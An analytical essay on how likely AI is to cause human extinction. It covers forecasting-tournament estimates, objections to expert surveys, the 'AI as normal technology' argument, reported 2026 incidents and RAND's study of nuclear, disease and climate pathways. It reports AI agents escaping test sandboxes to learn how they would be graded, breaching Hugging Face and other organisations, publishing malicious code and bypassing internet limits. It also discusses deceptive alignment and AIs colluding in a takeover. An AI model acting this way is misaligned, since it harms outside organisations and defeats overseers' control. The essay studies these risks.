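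| Cause, by 2100 | Who | More than 10% of humanity dies | Extinction | Implied conditional severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | Experts in all fields | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

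Both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would leave survivors. Still, superforecasters, the less worried group, apparently considered an AI catastrophe about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to be fatal to humanity. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because an AI can deliberately hunt down survivors.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether anyone would survive one. The experts' estimate for extinction was about 8 times the superforecasters'. Their estimate for catastrophe was 5.6 times as high, but their implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction was only 1.4 times as high (5.6 × 1.4 is about 8).

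The estimated chance that an AI catastrophe would be fatal to humanity also depends on its date. For catastrophes by 2030, the same calculation gives 6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters, and for those by 2050 it gives 22% and 4%. The earlier figures may be lower because forecasters expected early catastrophes to involve weaker systems. Astral Codex Ten lists several ways AI might kill a great many people but not everyone. For example, humans might fight a war against AI and win, a system might help terrorists build a biological weapon without having any plan of its own, or an AI might defeat humanity and let people live.

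These percentages are only rough, because dividing one median by another can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's ratio. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 30%, and the chance of extinction at 3.2%, 0.6% and 3% respectively. The medians are 12% and 3%, the same as the AI experts', and their ratio is 25%. But the forecasters' individual ratios are 80%, 5% and 10%, so the median ratio is 10%. Checking whether something similar happened in the tournament would require the individual answers.

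The samples were also small, with about 30 AI experts answering each question. It isn't clear how much these experts knew about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he came across only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The institute says its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

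### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Critics have paid most attention to the AI Impacts surveys, partly because journalists quote them so often.

Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey replied, and those who did may be unusually concerned about AI. Grace replies that this response rate is normal for a survey of its size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but only around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and AI Impacts had invited about 20,000. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who reply have different views from those who don't. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit when asked about extinction.

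Grace also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction, yet their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the overall median. It is weaker evidence about the mean, or about the share of researchers who gave 10% or more, because a small group of very worried people can raise those figures without moving the median.

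Some bias surely remains. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia also took part less often, but gave higher estimates of the risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticizes AI Impacts for recruiting from six general AI venues and leaving out AI ethics conferences, where researchers may see the dangers differently.

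Some researchers have also criticized the framing of the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Scientific American also notes that some of AI Impacts' money comes from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made AI one of its main concerns.

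Grace responds to the concern about framing by saying that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. On funding, she says that such surveys have been easy to fund, so there is little reason to please anyone. Dietterich is right that some of the questions assume very powerful machines, but the general question about extinction or disempowerment does not, and its median was still 5%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer, because a respondent who had to explain how AI would reach people on remote islands might well have given a lower number, or might have thought of a method and given a higher one.

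A third complaint is that people who rarely work with small probabilities may write a round number like 5% when they mean "almost certainly not". In one experiment from the 2022 tournament project, researchers gave respondents examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower. A fall of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

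Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%, and many respondents gave far more than 5%. One would also expect people who have thought a lot about the subject to have corrected such a basic mistake, yet they give similar or slightly higher numbers. She adds that nobody knows whether the "1 in X" answers are more accurate, because examples of very rare events may push people towards very small numbers.

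But rounding makes the median less informative. So many people answered exactly 5% in 2023 that, by Grace's calculation, the median would have stayed at 5% even if a tenth of the sample had been missing from the unconcerned end. Such clustering can also make the median jump suddenly. It doubled to 10% in the following round, and a fairly modest change of opinion might have been enough to move it from one popular round number to the next.

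More broadly, Dietterich argues that most respondents haven't done a careful risk analysis, and Grace largely agrees. She calls the answers rough estimates and says experts' forecasts are often inconsistent. She defends the surveys by saying that people used to claim nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the surveys show this is false.

Language models' estimates aren't an independent check. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations the models gave with their estimates mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources, so their median estimate of 10% probably reflects what people had already written.

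### Forecasters' track record

No one can check a forecast of human extinction by 2100 for many decades, or at all if extinction occurs. Extinction forecasters have therefore never been able to learn from their mistakes the way weather forecasters do every day. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies this slow feedback as a basic problem for forecasting tournaments.

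Even if people are still alive in 2100, their survival will be little evidence of which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the AI experts gave it 97%, so someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should then favour the superforecasters by only about 50.7 to 49.3.

The institute tried to address this problem with "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will say. People who were good at this gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts (just five people) it was 0.24%. This is only weak evidence that the low numbers are right. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small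 community whose members often discuss forecasts together. If a group shares a mistake, reciprocal scoring still rewards participants for predicting the group's mistaken answer.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did, and superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

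| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

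On average, experts assigned the actual results about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. But four results are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, or another that extended the current trend. Forecasters' accuracy also had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risk, so it gives no clear reason to trust the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

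Forecasters have sometimes done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, apparently in part because some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend.

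The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress justify giving their 0.38% estimate less weight, but they don't justify any particular higher number. A person can underestimate how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Faster progress also hasn't clearly made experts more pessimistic. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100. The experts on the institute's 2026 panel, who are different people, gave 10% even assuming rapid progress.

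### What happened when the two sides talked

The tournament's organisers had hoped that discussion would bring experts and superforecasters closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, changed either side's forecasts little. Critics suggested that participants had spread their attention over too many questions, and that many had never heard a good case for taking AI risk seriously.

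The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The institute found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and also funds work on AI safety.

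The work lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned AI risk experts in seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers ought to change someone's mind. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 cruxes.

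The sceptics' median estimate for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had told them. Another moved some probability to takeovers that would not meet the study's definition of existential catastrophe. By the end, both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

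Knowing what AI will be like in 2030 wouldn't close the gap either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

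The two groups also disagreed widely about mass death, so their dispute was not mainly about whether a few people would survive. The concerned group's median probability for an event in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%. The sceptics thought such an event several times more likely than existential catastrophe, as one would expect of people who think killing everyone is hard.

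The two sides' estimates were much closer over longer periods. Both thought that AI would probably exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. These outcomes cover much more than existential catastrophe, so the longer period may explain only part of the agreement. But the sceptics expected AI to take much longer to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

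A follow-up to the 2022 tournament separates the effect of time a little better. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour exists by 2070, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while AI experts put it at 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only a little over twice as high for 2200. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will be fatal may therefore be about timing.

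The remaining disagreement seems to be about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and feared that people would fare no better against something more intelligent than themselves. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned side relies on theory because it has to argue against the historical record. Another agreed that this was probably why, but said that a complicated argument that fails to persuade forecasters with good records is probably a bad one.

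## The argument that AI harms will be stopped before they become catastrophic

Many people who think extinction is very unlikely expect AI to cause small disasters first, and companies and governments to learn from them in time to prevent a catastrophe. If they are right, it hardly matters whether anyone could survive a catastrophe or whether an AI in control would spare people, because neither situation would arise.

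The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people can stay in control of AI, as they have of earlier technologies, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, comparing it to electricity and the internet.

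They give no probability of catastrophe, because they think nobody has a sound basis for one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but AI catastrophes have no such record. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the dangers they consider, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. But astronomers could track the asteroid years before any impact, while nobody yet has a reliable way to measure what a future AI system will aim for.

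### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to use them. Methods can improve very fast, but the later stages take years or decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are two years old, but in a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected change to take decades.

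Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. The tool had done well in internal tests, but in practice it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators often require caution.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are likely to discover an AI system's dangerous misunderstandings before they can do much harm, because a system has to behave well in small jobs before it gets large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws and stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

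The filter works only if harm comes from systems that organisations have chosen to adopt, and if that harm grows at roughly the same pace as adoption. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge a large exception in their May 2026 follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process. A criminal group can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Others who hold the moderate-harm view regard such attackers as the main danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans" than about AI killing everyone.

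The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. Yet the forecasters on the LEAP panel named military systems as one of the most likely causes of a deadly AI event, and an army at war may be far less willing than a hospital to wait before using a new AI system.

### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

A misaligned system that got past the filter would still need enough power to do catastrophic damage. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that human power comes from technology, because our bodies and brains have hardly changed since ancient times. People can also use AI as a tool, so a misaligned system would be competing against people with AI systems of their own.

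AI is far better than people at chess because fast calculation is decisive there. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It would be harder for an AI to take over if it couldn't talk people into helping it or foresee how governments would respond.

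But these are only two of the skills that could bring power. Another is breaking into computers, where speed and persistence matter a lot. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 actions that AI agents took during an attack on it in July 2026. The agents took these actions in five days, at a rate of about 3,500 a day.

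Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that had improved itself might still need permission to use a laboratory, for example, or have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

This part of the argument depends on people having trustworthy AI tools that are nearly as capable as the dangerous system. If the best available tools are copies of that system, "humans with AI" may be no stronger than humans alone.

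### Better defences

AI helps defenders as well as attackers. For years, programmers have had automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download these tools, including criminals, but they became a standard part of defence because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and could test them thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help defenders in a similar way. They also think it will help to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to detect deception by other AI systems, whose inner workings developers can examine.

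Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues by the same reasoning that AI that can design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it. This is true, but the vaccine is harder to deploy, because a virus spreads by itself while somebody has to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. People would be dying in the meantime, and the vaccine could arrive too late.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers may have an advantage for a while. When the first malware spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They say the transition to AI won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

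One proposal for limiting AI harms is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. Measures include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and payments to people who find security flaws. Supporters prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because publicly available models are only months behind the best ones and a single leak or cheaper training method could defeat the restrictions.

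But resilience requires many institutions to do their jobs competently. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming and that federal action is lacking even on measures that both sides of the debate support. They describe their view as both a prediction and a prescription. They make a good case that people could contain most of the damage from AI, but this doesn't establish that people will do so.

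### Warnings before the worst

Past disasters have often led to better rules. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices collapsed within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading, and markets then adopted new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Cruise, a self-driving car company, put its cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety was one reason Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. In both cases people could see what had happened, knew who or what to blame, and had time to act before the next failure.

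Some LEAP forecasters expected AI to follow this pattern, with protective rules arriving before a global catastrophe. The expert panel gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count towards the forecast because the models had already been released, but it showed that a government can act within days when it wants to.

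The experts' dates are less reassuring. If a restriction of this kind has only an even chance of being in place by 2030, the world may well have to rely on companies restraining themselves if AI becomes very dangerous by 2028. Some forecasters thought this voluntary restraint would take the place of government action.

### Many AIs of similar power

Another argument is that AI systems would have reasons not to attempt a takeover even if people did nothing to stop them. If many systems have comparable power, none can take over without fighting the rest, and one that tried and failed could lose everything. An AI that can earn a fortune by lawful work would do better to trade. It would also have a reason to support property rights, because newer and stronger systems will appear and it will want protection from them. Working people similarly support pensions because they will one day be old themselves.

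The argument holds only if no single AI system, and no group of cooperating systems, can become stronger than everyone else combined. Ruling out such a group is harder, because AIs that could easily defeat humans together might agree to share the gains among themselves, and laws that protect AIs from one another need not protect people. Fierce competition among the European empires did little for the people whose land they took. Defenders of the argument reply that people will still own capital, and that AIs that start seizing property from the weak would weaken rules they rely on. Even if they are right, people might slowly lose their influence over the future without any seizure of power.

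The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not keep one another in check. Against Moloch, a newsletter on AI risk, quotes an agent that recognised that the attack was outside its task but then reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." These agents came from one company and had the same assignment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how rival AIs with different owners would behave. But companies now run large numbers of similar agents together. Klainerman mentions a report that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 on one mathematical problem. If such agents share a fault, thousands of them would act more like one powerful system than like rivals that restrain one another.

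### Why the warnings might fail

People can only learn from harm they notice. A misaligned AI that understands its situation has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it, since acting early would get it shut down or retrained. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. Cautious adoption filters out systems that fail tests, so it would not stop a deceptive system that passes them on purpose.

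Even if testing caught nine out of ten misaligned systems, the one it missed would probably be the one best at deceiving people.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers already test for it, and they can look inside a model, which no employer can do with an employee. AI helps to detect deception as well as to carry it out. A model that deceived its developers would still face passwords, financial controls and other safeguards outside the model. These are real advantages, but the value of looking inside a model depends on how well people understand what they see. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a widespread view in the AI safety community that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. If agents do learn this, developers will lose one of their best sources of early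 warning.

Even a visible warning may not be enough if a company or country thinks it must keep going. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that competition between the United States and China could erode safety practices and the rules that govern them. They quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his administration's promise to dismantle regulatory barriers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, are driving many political decisions in 2025–2026.

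Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such races are an old problem with known solutions. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners cut corners on safety while other people suffered the consequences, until regulation stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor see less reason for countries to race, because a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly hurts itself, as with a badly run nuclear power station. That argument holds for a faulty medical tool, but it is much weaker for an AI agent that escapes onto the internet, because the agent can harm people anywhere and no world government exists to regulate countries as national regulators did steamboat operators.

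The time available to react may also shrink. If AI systems take over much of AI research, each generation could help to build the next one faster. Rendall and colleagues say this process may already have begun, given how much AI companies now rely on coding agents. They cite the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present speed, a law that took two years to pass would be responding to AI systems that were, at today's pace, 20 years out of date.

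Both optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters agreed that faster progress is riskier for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that research will speed up so much. An August 2026 essay from their team, listed in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance*, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. This is useful evidence about agents in mid-2026, but it would be unwise to base a plan for 2030 on it.

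### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the agents were trying to find out how the test would grade them. The agents reached internal credentials, a database, some source code, and five customer datasets that seemed related to test material, according to Dubach. They did not change any software that Hugging Face released. The company also found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

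At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that had been running since April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers, and tried to upload malicious code.

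Accounts of these incidents describe stolen data and compromised computers but mention no deaths or injuries. The known damage was far below the LEAP survey's threshold for a major harm event.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Here the harm came during testing, before any customer was involved, so slow adoption gave no protection. But the incidents support what they say about defence. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct it. It first tried leading American models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work, so it had to use a Chinese model. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that restrictions meant to stop attackers could leave defenders without good tools.

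The warning system worked, but slowly. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after the last recorded activity, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible. Marginal Revolution's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that nobody warned Hugging Face during the attack. The post calls the incident both "error-correcting", because people detected, contained and disclosed it, and a very serious breach.

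The RubyGems attack is a less encouraging example, since it took place in May and became widely known about four months later. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* cites it, along with a June breach of an Australian government health portal, as a sign of how much can go unreported. The European Union has one of the few laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, and the institute thinks even this law has important gaps.

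OpenAI could also have acted earlier. According to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*, the Financial Times reported that the company had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Earlier tests had shown models escaping their environments and attempting real damage. If so, small warnings came before the larger incident, much as optimists expect, but they didn't prevent it.

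WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that some experts say OpenAI was wrong to blame the technology. A commentary in Lawfare similarly criticises OpenAI for presenting a failure of containment as proof of its models' capabilities. If the cause was ordinary carelessness, better security should prevent a repeat, which supports the view that AI control needs no scientific breakthrough. That explanation gives less support to the view that institutions can be relied on, because one of the world's richest AI companies had neglected ordinary precautions while testing a system it knew to be good at hacking.

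### The response

Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials, tightened access to its computers and informed the police, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. OpenAI let researchers from METR spend a week at its offices investigating the attack. These responses are roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience, and most of them happened within weeks.

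The AI companies also slowed some of their own work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped external cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses cost money in a very competitive industry, which shows that restraint was still possible.

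Earlier measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the best example so far of early correction, because the company found the fault and acted on it before release.

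Governments did less. Franzen describes Amodei's call in September for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing AI development, with more outside observers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the Associated Press calls it a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". It is too early to know what the force will do.

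By Narayanan and Kapoor's own reasoning, a voluntary accord is unlikely to be enough. They say safety races end when regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause. In July, Hugging Face suffered the break-in, though OpenAI had run the test. A company that behaves well because the public is watching may behave differently in two years, when a rival is ahead and the press has moved on to other subjects.

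### From weak systems to strong ones

The events of 2026 are good evidence that people can notice and correct dangerous behaviour by AI systems when it is conspicuous. The agents at Hugging Face pursued a small, immediate goal and left thousands of recorded actions. A system with long-term aims and a better understanding of its situation would have strong reason to avoid an attack like that.

The record of caught escapes also has a selection bias, because it includes only the incidents that people detected. There is no evidence that an AI has already hidden copies of itself somewhere, but if one had done so undetected, the public record would look the same as it does now.

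Both sides can reasonably say that 2026 went as they expected. Narayanan and Kapoor expected accidents, followed by repairs and better security. People who fear a takeover expected AI agents to pursue aims their developers never intended and to break through barriers to achieve them. Since both sides predicted most of what happened, the incidents are only weak evidence for either view over the other.

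A more informative test would be whether escapes become rarer and less harmful as AI systems become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's September incident were only about ten weeks apart, which is too short a time to show a trend. Even a long period without detected escapes would be hard to interpret without better ways of looking inside the models, because it could mean either that safeguards had improved or that the systems had become better at avoiding them.

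## Whether nuclear war, disease or climate manipulation could kill everyone

Even if nobody stops an AI-caused disaster early, some people may survive because it never reaches them. The world's roughly 8.2 billion people live in places that include deserts, the Arctic and islands that a ship visits a few times a year, and they get their food in many different ways. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all these environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would have to do this despite people's efforts to understand and respond to it.

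Humanity's history gives some support to this argument. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural hazards have less than a 1-in-870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year. Even the epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas left about 10% of the indigenous population alive, by one estimate. But an AI might deliberately seek out survivors, which a natural virus can't do.

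### RAND's hypothesis

The best-known study of whether AI could physically kill everyone is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes its main findings, and Vermeer described the project himself in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

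The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed, and then tried to disprove it. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

Assuming at the outset that extinction is implausible is less biased than it may seem, since one convincing scenario would refute the assumption. The demand for conclusive proof matters more, because when researchers can't find such proof of an unprecedented event, the event may be impossible or just very hard to prove in advance. In aviation, the manufacturer has to show that a new plane is safe, and nobody expects the regulator to prove conclusively that it will crash.

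The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and reached a different conclusion about each.

### Nuclear war

RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the officials who make those decisions, or an AI might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. RAND took these dangers seriously but "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

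Vermeer argues that humanity would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all. People live too far apart for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Analysts usually consider much smaller wars than this. The largest of the four scenarios in the US National Academies' 2025 study of the environmental effects of nuclear war used 2,000 warheads, according to The Cipher Brief. That is about a sixth of the world's stock.

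Most deaths in a large nuclear war might come from famine, after smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and crops failed. One group of researchers, cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, leaving about 3 billion alive. Another group expects less soot and milder effects. The National Academies point out that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to their effects on society, so neither estimate is very reliable.

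Even the more pessimistic writers hesitate to predict extinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction* describes a decade of Ice Age temperatures in which most people starve, but says it is debatable whether everyone would die.

But RAND's conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. The global total peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, and a government or an AI that controlled the weapons factories could build more.

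### Disease

The RAND team was less confident about disease. It could not determine whether an AI-made pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer goes a little further in his article, where he says he thinks it would probably be possible to engineer pathogens that kill nearly everyone they infect, and that AI could help spread them around the world quickly.

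The main difficulty, in his view, is that some communities would isolate themselves once they knew a species-ending pandemic had begun. An AI would have to infect these communities anyway or kill them by other means. This is much harder than starting a pandemic, because the AI would have to keep acting after most of the people who run things had died.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely an engineered disease is to kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible path from a natural pandemic alone to human extinction. For engineered pandemics, he cites a paper that calls the likelihood of extinction "extremely low", and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over the next century. Ord's figure is more than 300 times the 0.01% that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. His estimate covers all existential catastrophes from engineered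 pandemics, not just extinction, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

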